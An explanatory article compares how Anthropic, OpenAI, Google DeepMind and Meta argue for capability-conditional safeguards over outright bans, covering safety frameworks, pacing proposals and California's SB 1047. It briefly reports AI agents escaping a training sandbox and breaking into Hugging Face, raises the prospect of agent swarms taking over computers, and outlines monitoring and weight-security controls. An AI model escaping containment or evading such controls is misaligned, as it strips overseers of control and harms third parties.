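# How frontier AI companies argue for conditional risk management over prohibitions

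## What is the difference between a conditional safeguard and a prohibition?

Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta all build frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models. Frontier AI companies mostly argue that development should continue, with protections that get stronger as the systems become more dangerous. Their critics, who include leading AI scientists and former heads of state, want governments to ban certain systems or abilities outright.

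The companies argue for conditional risk management, in which a developer may proceed as long as stated safeguards are in place for the level of danger its model has reached. A safeguard is any measure that lowers risk, such as software that blocks dangerous answers or security that keeps thieves from copying the model. A capability threshold is a described level of dangerous ability, such as being able to give real help in making a biological weapon. A model that reaches the threshold must have stronger safeguards. Each company links its thresholds to its safeguards in a published safety framework, such as Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy or OpenAI's Preparedness Framework. A prohibition, or red line, forbids a kind of system, capability or use regardless of what safeguards the developer offers.

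The two positions overlap a good deal, because an if-then rule forbids proceeding whenever its condition fails. In the UK government's *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety*, responsible scaling means that a company sets risk thresholds in advance, commits to specific mitigations at each one, and is prepared to pause development or deployment if those mitigations are missing. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models for dangerous abilities, lists this pause commitment among the shared features of company policies. A company that keeps such a commitment bans itself from proceeding while the safeguards are missing. Proposed bans can also include conditions for lifting them.

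### Two proposed prohibitions

The Statement on Superintelligence of October 2025 calls for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence" that could be lifted under two conditions. The Future of Life Institute's *Prominent scientists, faith leaders, policymakers and artists call for a prohibition* lists these as broad scientific consensus that the work will be done safely and controllably, and strong public buy-in. The accompanying text, which Zvi Mowshowitz reproduced in *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now* when he signed, defines superintelligence as systems that significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks. It also describes "innovative AI tools" favorably, so the prohibition would apply to a future class of system and leave ordinary AI products legal. More than 50,000 people had signed by the time the Center for AI Safety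 published *AI Safety Newsletter #65*, including five Nobel laureates and political figures from both left and right.

Formally, the Statement is a conditional rule. But no developer could meet its two conditions by running tests and adding safeguards, because both conditions depend on what other people believe. The one-sentence text also leaves open who would certify a consensus and at what point short of superintelligence a company would have to stop.

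The Global Call for AI Red Lines, launched at the United Nations General Assembly in September 2025, urges governments to agree on red lines by the end of 2026, with "robust enforcement mechanisms". Three nonprofits organised it, and the letter specifies no particular red lines, as Wikipedia's *Global call for AI red lines* notes. The Verge gave two examples of what an agreement might cover: AI that impersonates a human being and AI that replicates itself. The Inter-Parliamentary Union, the world organisation of national parliaments, takes the call to mean categorical prohibitions on what people may build an AI system to do or use it for. On that reading, the lines have no expiry. The deadline applies only to reaching the agreement, and the call contains no test for lifting a line once governments have drawn it.

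Yet the organisers also want the red lines to build on companies' voluntary commitments and to hold every advanced developer to shared thresholds. Read this way, a red line is close to a company threshold made uniform and compulsory. That may be why some company insiders could sign, including OpenAI co-founder Wojciech Zaremba and Anthropic's chief information security officer, Jason Clinton.

### What divides the sides

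Even if both camps can accept "not until", they disagree partly about the default, meaning what happens to a model when the evidence about it is unclear. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), a model first goes through automated tests with preset warning levels. If it stays below them, the Safety Advisory Group, an internal panel of company leaders, may conclude that the model has not crossed a threshold and recommend no further action. Under the Statement on Superintelligence, the prohibition stays in place when the evidence is unclear. The companies sometimes choose the more cautious default themselves. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, a separate document written in May 2026 to meet legal requirements, reports that the company has treated models as over a threshold when it could not rule out that they had crossed it.

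Advocates of red lines and frontier AI companies both say that developers must make the case for safety. In March 2024 a group of scientists including Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Andrew Yao met in Beijing and called for red lines, as FAR.AI reported in *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines* (2024). IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence*, from the same series of dialogues, says developers must demonstrate convincingly that their systems will not cross the lines, through rigorous testing, quantitative guarantees or mathematical proof. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) similarly recommends that every frontier developer make "a strong argument" for safety at each threshold. In September 2026 OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* went further and argued that structured safety documentation should be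 required before any frontier reinforcement learning run (training by trial and reward) continues. The remaining question is whom the developer must convince.

At Anthropic, the chief executive and a designated Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether the company's risk assessment is adequate. If the argument relies heavily on marginal risk, meaning the danger a model adds to what other available models already pose, the board of directors and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body set up to hold the company to its mission, must also approve. At OpenAI, the Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations, the company's leadership decides, and a board committee oversees the process. Advocates of red lines want somebody outside the company to judge. The Inter-Parliamentary Union treats the limit of acceptable risk as a judgement about what a society is willing to accept, and therefore as a matter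 for elected representatives. Anthropic partly agrees, writing that its industry-wide recommendations would probably work best if third parties decided which developers must argue for the safety of their systems and which arguments are good enough.

Conditional safeguards and prohibitions also differ in how easily they can be changed. Anthropic's chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer propose amendments to the company's policy, and the board approves them after consulting the Trust. Anthropic's public log (2026) shows that four versions of the policy took effect between 24 February and 26 May 2026, the last of which revised the threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons. A treaty or statute would take far longer to change, which its supporters consider an advantage.

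The last two of these four differences seem to matter most. If an outside regulator judged the safety arguments and only a legislature could change the thresholds, a conditional rule would be hard to tell apart from a ban with conditions for lifting it.

### One threshold, step by step

Anthropic's threshold for chemical and biological weapons is an example of a conditional rule. The threshold is met if a model could significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain such weapons and use them with serious potential for catastrophe. The 2026 wording covers non-novel weapons, and a separate, higher threshold covers help to expert-backed teams seeking something far worse than COVID-19.

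From October 2024, Anthropic no longer relied on a fixed list of tests with pass marks. Its staff instead had to make an affirmative case that a new model was still sufficiently far from the threshold. In spring 2025, they could not make that case for Claude Opus 4. In one trial, participants drafted plans for acquiring a biological weapon, some using only ordinary internet resources and others also using the model. The group with Opus 4 scored about two and a half times as high as the group without it. This did not prove that the model had crossed the threshold, and Anthropic said only that it could no longer rule this out.

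Under the policy then in force, that was enough to require stronger safeguards, which Anthropic labels AI Safety Level 3, or ASL-3. They come in two parts. The deployment standard deals with misuse by customers, and in October 2024 Anthropic had sketched four layers for it:

- access controls, which vet the few users who need looser restrictions, such as safety testers;
- classifiers, which are smaller AI models that screen each request and each answer while the main model is still writing it;
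- slower monitoring after the fact, in which a cheap model scans conversations and passes suspicious ones to a stronger model;
- a rapid response to jailbreaks, the tricks by which users get round a model's restrictions.

The security standard deals with theft of the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone who has the weights can run the model. The plans included requiring more than one person to approve access to the weights, granting that access temporarily instead of permanently, and planting decoy files of fake weights to expose intruders.

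Anthropic activated the ASL-3 safeguards on 22 May 2025, the day it released Claude Opus 4, and described the step as precautionary. Eight days earlier, it had narrowed the security standard by amending a footnote. The standard had excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working under state compromise, but the amendment extended the exclusion to sophisticated insiders and state-compromised insiders generally. Anthropic called this a minor revision, but it changed the condition just before the company had to meet it. A developer facing an external rule could not have done that alone.

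Claude Opus 4 shows most clearly how a conditional safeguard differs from a prohibition. Anthropic sold the model with filters and security controls in place, but left any dangerous knowledge it had in its weights. A red line against building any system that gives novices serious help with biological weapons would have applied to the ability itself, however good the filters were. Conditional risk management allows the ability if the developer can contain it, so safety depends on how well the containment works. Anthropic now promises to maintain or improve the ASL-3 protections but adds that it "cannot make guarantees" against attackers who keep adapting.

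### Four frameworks compared

The four companies' frameworks share this basic design and differ in where it bites. The table gives the version and date for each.

| Company and version | What triggers action | Training or release? | Does it ever require stopping? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, version 3.0 (24 February 2026), amended to 3.3 (26 May 2026) | Described abilities in chemical and biological weapons, sabotage by AI systems, and automated research | Both: regular risk reports cover released models and the riskier internal ones | In two scenarios, both of which depend on what competitors are doing |
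| OpenAI, version 2 (15 April 2025) | High or Critical capability in biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, or AI self-improvement | High: mainly release, plus security during development. Critical: development as well | Yes, at Critical, until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards |
| Google DeepMind, version 3 (September 2025) | Critical capability levels, with alert thresholds set below them | Mainly release, plus security for weights and some large-scale internal use | A hold on release or development is a possible response, not an automatic one |
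| Meta, Frontier AI Framework (February 2025) | High or critical risk of a defined catastrophic outcome | High: release. Critical: development | Yes, at critical, if Meta cannot mitigate the risk |

OpenAI sets two capability levels, High and Critical. A High capability significantly increases the risk of severe harm through an existing route. OpenAI defines severe harm as death or grave injury to thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. In biology, High means meaningful help to a novice in creating a known threat, which is very close to Anthropic's threshold. A Critical capability creates an unprecedented route to severe harm, for example by enabling an expert to develop a novel agent as dangerous as the worst known pathogens. OpenAI will not release a High model until safeguards sufficiently minimise the risk. For Critical models, safeguards must be in place during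 development, and in all three areas OpenAI's instruction is to "halt further development" until it has specified what adequate safeguards would be.

The halt is conditional rather than a prohibition, because it ends when OpenAI has written the missing standard and judges that it meets it. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical cyber ability in a coming model, Astra. By 1 September it had concluded that Astra could find unknown security flaws and exploit them across many well-protected systems without step-by-step human guidance. The announcement of that finding, *Path to Astra* (2026), also reported that OpenAI had delayed parts of development and judged the new safeguards sufficient. OpenAI released Astra broadly on 3 September but at first limited its most advanced cyber functions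 to a small group of testers, according to the company's *Safety overview* (2026). The Critical level therefore added conditions for release without ruling it out.

The 2025 text of the Preparedness Framework may soon change. In May 2026 OpenAI (2026) still described the framework as the foundation of its approach, but by August it was promising to revise it, in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). Pacing means deliberately slowing the growth of capabilities so that safety work can keep up, without halting development. The company's legal document sets the threshold for harm at more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from a single incident, which is much lower than in the voluntary framework. It also rules out deployment when the remaining risk exceeds acceptable levels, unless further mitigation brings the risk down.

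Anthropic's policy has moved away from automatic stopping. The 2024 version kept a commitment not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards, but in the 2026 rewrite Anthropic no longer makes this commitment unilaterally. The company now separates what it plans to do regardless of others from what it recommends for the whole industry. It promises to delay development only if either it has a clear lead in highly capable models but lacks a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or all its close competitors can make such an argument but its own protections fall short of theirs. Version 3.1 added that Anthropic remains free to pause whenever it sees fit, but this doesn't commit it to pausing.

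The contrast between conditional safeguards and prohibitions is sharpest for AI that speeds up AI research, which could lead to recursive self-improvement, where AI systems drive the development of successively more capable ones. Anthropic's threshold is a model that could compress two years of 2018–2024 progress into one. One of OpenAI's markers for its Critical threshold is a full generation of improvement in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months. Anthropic's threshold is therefore lower, at roughly a twofold speed-up rather than a fivefold one, though the baselines differ. Crossing it triggers heavier monitoring, security research and outside review of Anthropic's risk reports, whereas OpenAI's policy, at least on paper, requires a halt.

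Google DeepMind sets critical capability levels for misuse, AI research and models that might work against their operators. Its tests are meant to raise an alert before a model reaches one of these levels, and the company then draws up a response. Before the company releases a model that has reached a level externally, its staff write a safety case, a structured argument that the risk is acceptable, and an internal governance body has to accept it. Large-scale internal use of models with the most advanced AI research abilities needs a similar review.

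Meta starts by describing catastrophic outcomes in cybersecurity and in chemical and biological weapons, then asks what a model would contribute to the scenarios that lead to them. A model that gives significant help is high risk, and Meta doesn't release it until mitigations lower the risk. A model that would uniquely enable a scenario is critical, and Meta stops development if it cannot mitigate the danger. Because of the word "uniquely", a model isn't critical if another available tool would work as well, however dangerous the model is.

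### What the companies have agreed together

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum in July 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined the following year. This industry nonprofit supports safety research, develops good practice and helps its members share information about risks, but it cannot block a member's release. Its papers on safety frameworks describe thresholds as points set in advance at which a developer must take further measures, with each company choosing its own. OpenAI lists the Forum among the groups whose feedback it uses to decide which capabilities to track.

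The companies came closest to a shared prohibition at the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024, where sixteen developers, including Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Each promised to set thresholds at which severe risks would be intolerable unless adequately mitigated, and to publish a framework before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. They also promised, "in the extreme", not to develop or deploy a model at all if they could not keep its risks below those thresholds. Meta published its framework a week before the Paris summit, and OpenAI's *Paris Summit Update on Voluntary Commitments* (2025) presented the Preparedness Framework as part of the company's progress.

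The Seoul promise covers development as well as release and makes no exception for a company whose rivals press ahead. In that respect it is stricter than Anthropic's 2026 policy. But it is voluntary. The signatories agreed to consult others, including their home governments where appropriate, but each sets its own thresholds, so a company can keep the promise by choosing thresholds that its existing safeguards already meet.

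## Why do the companies prefer conditions to bans?

Anthropic's *The case for targeted regulation*, from October 2024, is the fullest early statement of this argument. The company wrote that it could see the first signs of catastrophic risks but did not know when the real dangers would arrive. It therefore argued that burdens should be proportionate to a model's capabilities, and that rules should be revised as measurements improve and early guesses turn out wrong. Under such a system, a quick test clears a model that could not cause a catastrophe, and its developer faces no further delay. A ban would impose its full burden at once, perhaps years before the danger exists.

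Anthropic was not asking governments to wait. Scores on SWE-bench, a test made of real programming problems, had risen from 1.96% to 49% in a year, and the company wanted action on AI policy within eighteen months. It described policies like its own as a prototype for regulation rather than a substitute, and named three elements that a good law would need:

- Transparency. Companies would have to publish their policies and the results of their risk tests, and somebody would need a way to check that these statements are true.
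- Incentives for better practice. A company that only had to be transparent could openly declare very weak safeguards. Regulators might therefore name the dangers that each policy must address, or set the standard it must meet. Anthropic was unsure which mechanism was best but felt strongly that it should be flexible.
- Simplicity and focus. Anthropic feared that pointless burdens would discredit the useful ones.

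OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* also argues for continuing to build AI. It says that theory alone cannot predict every problem, so developers have to learn about safety by releasing systems in stages and testing them in the real world.

The case for conditions depends on companies noticing a threshold before they cross it. Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers to warn about superintelligence, objected in TIME in March 2023 that the key thresholds beyond human-level intelligence may not be obvious, that nobody can calculate in advance what happens when, and that a laboratory might cross a critical line without knowing it. Anthropic's uncertainty about whether Claude Opus 4 had crossed a threshold partly supports him. Uncertainty about timing favours flexible rules only as long as mistakes are recoverable. Acting as if a model has crossed the line makes sense when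 there is still time to add filters, but it is much less reassuring for a system that might resist its operators, because an accident could be the first clear evidence that the system had crossed the line.

### What a halt would cost

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* in September 2026 that AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years. His father died of a disease that became curable a few years later, so he does not see delay as harmless. Similarly, the first reason OpenAI's 2023 *Governance of superintelligence* gives for building the technology at all is that it will lead to a much better world.

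Critics answer that most of what people already value in AI does not depend on superintelligence. UNSW BusinessThink's *Putting the regulatory brakes on the AI superintelligence race* lists diagnosis, scientific discovery and education among AI's achievements and notes that none of them required a system that can outthink humanity. This argument applies better to present benefits than to future ones, because nobody knows how many of the cures Amodei describes would need a system far more capable than people.

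A halt also postpones benefits, whereas a large enough catastrophe would end them. Suppose, as a rough illustration, that a year's delay lowers the chance of losing all the benefits by one percentage point. If every year of benefits counts equally, the delay is worthwhile when the benefits would otherwise have lasted more than a hundred years. People who die during that year would still miss the benefits, which is Amodei's point. But the argument from benefits cannot by itself show that the harm from delay outweighs the reduction in risk. Amodei now accepts that harm, at least for a slowdown that gains "an extra year or two".

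### If only the careful firm stops

The companies' third argument is that if a careful company stops, less careful rivals will lead AI development. Amodei wrote in September that not building AI either deprives humanity of its benefits or "simply places AI in the hands of authoritarian powers". In a paper on two scenarios for the United States and China in 2028, Anthropic argued that democracies must lead because whoever leads can shape the rules and norms for AI.

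The argument depends on how much a careful firm's absence would raise the risk from its competitors. Suppose two firms are building powerful AI. The careful one has a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe and the careless one a 3% chance, independently of each other. The chance that both avoid it is 0.99 × 0.97, or 96.03%, so the total risk is 3.97%. If the careful firm stops and the careless firm's risk doesn't change, the total falls to 3%. Stopping therefore lowers the total risk unless it raises the careless firm's risk by more than 0.97 percentage points, about a third of its original level.

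A careful firm adds some risk of its own, so being safer than its rival isn't enough. It also has to reduce the risk from other firms by at least as much as it adds, which is easier when there are more of them. With three careless firms at 3% risk each, the careful firm offsets its own risk if its presence lowers each one's risk by about a third of a percentage point. But if it speeds up the race, it raises the risk from all three.

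Amodei believes the good influence is large. In his November essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he describes a "Race to the Top", in which one company shows that responsible practices are possible and market forces push the others to copy them. When people join Anthropic because of some practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and he says those companies then become much more interested in it. He is describing what he has seen as an insider and does not measure the effect. He also concedes that the method works best for the leading company and that "being ahead also accelerates the field". *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) responds that Anthropic draws its competitors into the race to advance AI as well as the Race to the Top, which is a bad trade if its "top" is still far too low.

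Evidence on how rivals respond would help to settle this. The case for staying in the race would be stronger if a departing firm's customers and researchers went mostly to a careless competitor, which then released models sooner and tested them less. It would be weaker if the remaining firms slowed down after a strong competitor left, or if investors put less money into frontier AI. Safety practices that rivals copy from a careful firm support the case only if the rivals would not have adopted them anyway. Other developers did publish frameworks after Anthropic's first policy in September 2023, but several had also promised governments at the Seoul summit that they would.

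In September 2026, OpenAI paused training and testing of its most capable models after an agent escaped from a training sandbox. The pause came "at a real competitive cost", according to the company's account in Constantin (2026), *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*. This suggests that stopping hurts the company that stops, but it doesn't show that any other company became more dangerous as a result.

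The sum also leaves out who ends up with the power, which is much of what worries Amodei about China. *AI and nationalism are a deadly combination* replies that "authoritarian" describes how a state treats its own people and does not make it a threat to others. That is logically fair, but a government with a decisive lead in AI would have means of coercion that no government has now, and its neighbours would have reason to care how it was ruled.

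Even if it is right, the argument from rivals only counts against one company stopping alone. In the example, a ban that both firms obeyed would cut the risk to zero. To reject a universal ban, the companies must also argue that nobody could enforce it. OpenAI did so in 2023, when it wrote that stopping superintelligence would require something like a global surveillance regime and might still fail. Amodei made a similar argument in January 2026, though he was arguing for a slowdown eight months later. His essay *The Adolescence of Technology* called stopping or even substantially slowing AI "fundamentally untenable", because authoritarian countries would continue and he saw no way to make them stop.

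### The turn to pacing

The shift became public on 28 July 2026 with *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement by employees of frontier AI companies. They warned that the companies might be close to automating AI research, and that capabilities could then advance faster than anyone's ability to understand or control them. They wrote that each company and country is under pressure not to slow down alone, and that the world lacks the tools for a coordinated slowdown. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop those tools. A later version of the statement had 1,386 signers.

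The signers of the statement asked for an option to slow down later. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, reported that they did not ask any company to slow down at that moment, and quoted Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many signers, as saying that "they don't want a pause". In *The Pacing of the Frontier*, Mowshowitz quoted the commentator Daniel Eth, who compared pausing to stepping on a car's brakes and pacing to not bolting on a giant rocket engine, at least until somebody can turn it off.

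Amodei and Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, signed the statement. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, did not, but Anthropic and OpenAI both endorsed it, as Mowshowitz noted in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*.

In September Amodei went further and wrote that companies must improve their models more slowly. One reason was that AI had been speeding up its own development across the industry since roughly that summer. The other was that in July, OpenAI's agents had broken out of a test and into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Amodei feared that within six to twelve months a similar but more capable swarm could take over a large share of the internet's computers and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

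He also said he had seen little sense in the 2023 call for a six-month pause because it was unclear what anyone would do with the extra time. The models of 2023 could not act coherently in the world or deceive anyone to a significant degree, so studying their alignment would have been like studying human psychology through experiments on bacteria. Current models can do both, and researchers can learn from them.

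This is a good reason for researchers to prefer extra time now to extra time in 2023. It is a weaker argument against a pause in 2023, because governments could also have used one to work out how to verify an agreement. The July statement, which Amodei signed, says the world still lacks the tools to do this. The timing he favors is also hard to get right, because a slowdown has to come late enough for the models to be worth studying and early enough for their failures to be survivable. The companies whose models are failing are poorly placed to find that point alone.

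Amodei's plan has three steps, and training would continue throughout. First, outside evaluators would work inside each company with access like an employee's. Anthropic committed to this step on its own. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, with government help where the law makes coordination difficult. Third, democracies would seek agreement with authoritarian governments.

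Amodei's November essay added principles for legislation, including a speed limit on recursive self-improvement. He still considers stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", because he thinks authoritarian states must not build it first, its benefits are great, and companies can build it safely. He wrote that Anthropic would stop if it ever came to believe that companies could not. Mowshowitz complains that Amodei asserts this belief in safety more than he argues for it, which matters because the other two reasons would not justify continuing without it.

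### A ceiling without a number

By October, some people in the industry were discussing a limit on AI's intelligence. Newton (2026), in *Does intelligence need a hard cap?*, found an emerging push for one at The Curve, an annual conference in Berkeley for AI executives, officials and nonprofit leaders. OpenAI took up the idea on 30 November in *People must remain in control of the future*, by Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman. They treat human control as the reason both to keep building AI and to limit how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people.

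The proposal's first principle is to set "evolving limits" on how smart superintelligence becomes compared with people. These limits can loosen as safety methods improve and human abilities grow. The second principle is that developers should have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before they pass each capability threshold. Altman and Brockman also wrote that they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender humanity's control over its future, and that every frontier company should be willing to say the same.

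They suggest perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text, as a shared measure. A perplexity of four means the model predicts as well, on average, as if it were choosing among four equally likely next words, so a lower score is better. (Formally, it is the exponential of the average negative log probability the model gave to each word that actually came next.) Pachocki had published OpenAI's own scores a few days earlier, even though the scores help competitors see where the company stands. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a METR employee who doubted that perplexity was exactly the right metric for pacing but preferred it to counting computing power, because much of the recent acceleration comes from using that power more efficiently. The score describes the base model, before the training that turns it into an agent, so two models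 with the same score could differ a good deal in what they can do.

As Constantin pointed out, OpenAI did not say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance, or what would happen to a company that broke the rules. It said only that the first limit should depend on whether people can still monitor what models do, and that society must decide how far superintelligence should exceed human intelligence. Downes (2026), in *People must remain in control of the future*, called the principles a fancy way of saying that there are no limits. That is too harsh on the promise never to give up human control to build superintelligence, but it fairly describes a limit that OpenAI has not yet set.

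The proposal also greatly weakens the claim that nobody could enforce a ban, because a shared limit needs an agreed measure, inspectors and penalties, and a ban would need much the same. The companies can still argue that governments would accept a ceiling more readily than a halt because their countries would keep the benefits below it, but that is a political objection to bans rather than a technical one.

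### Google DeepMind and Meta

In July, Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, called for a US-led standards body that would vet frontier models before release and could coordinate an industry-wide slowdown if they became too dangerous. According to Constantin (2026), in *Hassabis wants a FINRA-style referee for frontier AI*, his model is the watchdog that Wall Street firms fund and the government oversees. By October he sounded warier. In a Wall Street Journal interview, which the Chinese writer 程 (2026) relayed in *被谷歌下架的哈萨比斯，对AGI改口了*, he said that it was wrong to regulate what people do not yet fully understand, and that bad regulation does more harm than none. The two positions are compatible if he trusts an expert body more than a legislature, but in October he was arguing for waiting, which he had not done in July.

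DeepMind co-founder Shane Legg said in September that AI capabilities must not run ahead of safety. He said Amodei's proposed slowdown was worth considering, but that how to carry it out needed serious discussion. The Chinese news site 凤凰网科技 reported his remarks in *DeepMind联合创始人警告：AI能力不能跑在安全前面* (2026), citing the Financial Times.

Meta's leaders have said less. Its chief scientist for AI, Shengjia Zhao, and its director of alignment and risk, Summer Yue, signed the July statement. But in *Highlights From The Discourse On The Hugging Face Incident*, Scott Alexander found no signature from Mark Zuckerberg or Hassabis soon after publication, and no endorsement from either company's corporate account.

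### The case for prohibiting superintelligence now

Amodei took the Hugging Face incident as a reason to slow down. In *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can* (September 2026), Andrea Miotti, who founded and runs the campaign group ControlAI, argues that governments should go further and prohibit superintelligence now "instead of waiting for another warning shot". His complaint applies to any policy that relies on learning from accidents, since such a policy assumes that each accident will be small enough to learn from.

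Miotti had already answered the point about rivals in June, when he argued in *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence* that no country has an interest in building AI that could wipe out humanity. A guest commentary published by RUSI, a British defence think tank, makes the same case and proposes that Britain first prohibit the development of superintelligence on its own soil, then build a coalition of states to prohibit it globally.

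If every government believed that superintelligence was uncontrollable, none would have a reason to race, and they would largely comply with a treaty without being forced to. A government that thought it could keep control would still be tempted to cheat. Amodei thinks that control is possible, and leaders in Beijing or Washington might too. Miotti and the companies therefore disagree mostly about whether anyone can build such a system safely, and less about competition.

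### Why uses are different

Anthropic does defend some fixed limits. It refuses to supply its models for mass domestic surveillance or for fully autonomous weapons, which choose and attack targets without human involvement. It held to both limits in a dispute with the US Department of War in February 2026. The principle comes from *The Adolescence of Technology*, which The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO warns democracies must protect themselves from their own AI* summarised as saying that democracies should use AI only in ways that don't make them more like their autocratic adversaries.

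The limit on surveillance fits that principle best. Safeguards lower the chance that a system goes wrong, but mass surveillance does harm when the system works as intended, and better engineering makes the harm worse. No test result could make it acceptable, so a flat refusal makes sense. The limit on weapons is closer to a conditional rule. Amodei said during the dispute that fully autonomous weapons might one day be critical to national defence, but that current models were not reliable enough to power them. A sufficiently reliable model would remove that objection, but not the worry that a few people could command an army without anyone else's consent.

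Capabilities are harder to forbid because they serve both good and bad purposes. The knowledge that could help someone make a pathogen also helps researchers develop vaccines. In 2024 Anthropic made a similar argument against regulating general models use by use, because a chatbot that can do almost anything has no fixed list of uses for a law to cover. That reasoning suits a product with millions of anonymous customers, but a supplier can refuse a military contract because it has one known customer and a stated purpose.

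The argument that rivals would step in also applies to uses of AI, since another supplier can take a contract that Anthropic turns down. Anthropic accepts that outcome for surveillance and weapons, but argues that if it alone halted development, others would take the lead. The two cases differ because refusing a contract loses the company revenue and favour with the government but leaves it free to keep building more capable models.

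## Which laws have the companies supported and opposed?

In February 2024, Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, introduced Senate Bill 1047 (SB 1047), which would have made conditional risk management compulsory for the most expensive AI models. California's legislature passed it that August. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed the bill. Anthropic asked for large changes, got roughly half of what it wanted, and then leaned cautiously in favour.

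### What SB 1047 required

The final text of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) covered any model whose training took more than 10^26 computing operations and cost more than $100 million. It also covered any model that a developer made by spending more than $10 million on substantial further training of a covered model. From 2027, a state agency could have adjusted the computing thresholds, but the dollar thresholds would have changed only with inflation.

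The bill dealt with "critical harm", which included mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, and mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage from a cyberattack on critical infrastructure. It also included harm on that scale from a model that acted with little human oversight and did something that would be a serious crime if a person did it, and other harms of similar gravity. The definition excluded harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere, which resembles the companies' reasoning about marginal risk.

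Before training began, a developer had to secure the model against theft and misuse, be able to shut it down promptly, and write a safety and security protocol. The protocol had to set out the developer's safeguards, its tests for unreasonable risk, and the conditions under which it would shut the model down. An outsider had to be able to tell whether the developer was following the protocol. The developer had to publish a redacted copy and show the full version to the state's attorney general on request. Before release, it had to test the model, keep records that would let others repeat the tests, and take reasonable care to put appropriate safeguards in place. From 2026, an independent auditor would check compliance every year.

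Under the bill, a developer could not release a covered model if there was "an unreasonable risk" that it would cause or materially enable critical harm. The same rule applied to using the model inside the company for anything except training, evaluation and legal compliance. The rule did not cover training, so OpenAI's framework, which halts development at the Critical level, is stricter on that point.

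Earlier drafts of SB 1047 let the state seek penalties from a company that had broken the rules but harmed nobody. Amendments in mid-August limited civil penalties to violations that caused harm or an imminent risk to public safety, as Calvin explains in *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*, written for a campaign group that backed the bill. The amendments also required developers to take "reasonable care" against catastrophe instead of providing "reasonable assurance" and removed a planned regulator, the Frontier Model Division.

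The maximum penalty was 10% of the cost of the computing power used in training, rising to 30% for later violations. The attorney general could still ask a court for an order before any harm occurred, but Calvin notes that California courts grant such orders only against wrongful acts that threaten irreparable injury.

### Anthropic's two letters

On 23 July, before those amendments, Anthropic (2024) told the Assembly Appropriations Committee that it did not support the bill but would if legislators made all its proposed changes. It agreed that private companies lack adequate incentives to manage catastrophic risks. It objected mainly to enforcement before any harm had occurred. Anthropic's leaders had spent months drafting the company's Responsible Scaling Policy, but applying the policy to a product launch for the first time still exposed many ambiguities. The company therefore doubted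 that a new state agency with no experience of building frontier models could write better rules.

Anthropic proposed deterrence instead. Every covered developer would have to publish a protocol, but the state would not decide what went into it. If a catastrophe followed and a poor protocol had contributed to it, the developer would share liability. The legislature accepted some of these requests and refused others:

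| What Anthropic asked for in July | What the final bill did |
|---|---|
| Before harm, enforce only against missing or unimplemented protocols, false statements about them, and imminent catastrophic risks | Limited civil penalties for safety violations to cases of harm or imminent risk, but let the attorney general seek court orders more broadly |
| Abolish the Frontier Model Division | Abolished it, but gave its main tasks to an existing state agency |
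| Make the quality of the protocol a factor in judging reasonable care | Agreed |
| Drop a rule on uniform pricing for AI and computing | Agreed |
| Drop identity checks on large customers of computing providers | Kept the checks |
| Allow 15 days to report a safety incident | Kept the limit at 72 hours |

The amended bill was milder than Anthropic's proposal in one respect. A company that failed to publish a protocol could have faced a court order, but no civil penalty unless harm or imminent danger followed.

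Deterrence is limited because a company cannot pay more than it is worth, a problem the letter did not address. If a firm worth $50 billion caused $1 trillion of damage, its owners would bear at most 5% of the cost. Liability therefore gives the weakest incentive in the cases that worried Anthropic most.

In a second letter, on 21 August, Anthropic (2024) told Governor Gavin Newsom that the amended bill's benefits "likely outweigh its costs", though it was not certain. It expected the burden on companies like itself to be manageable. It still worried about the state's rules for auditors and the attorney general's power to seek court orders before any harm occurred, and asked the government to avoid overreach. Amodei, who signed the letter, also wrote that more prescriptive rules could make sense in as little as two to three years, once best practices were better established.

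### OpenAI, Google and Meta

OpenAI sent Wiener a letter opposing the bill on the same day. OpenAI (2024) supported the bill's aim of safe development but argued that the federal government should regulate frontier models because it has the expertise on weapons and national security. The company warned that a patchwork of state laws would slow innovation, drive engineers out of California and weaken the United States against China. The letter contains almost no criticism of the protocol, the tests or the bar on release.

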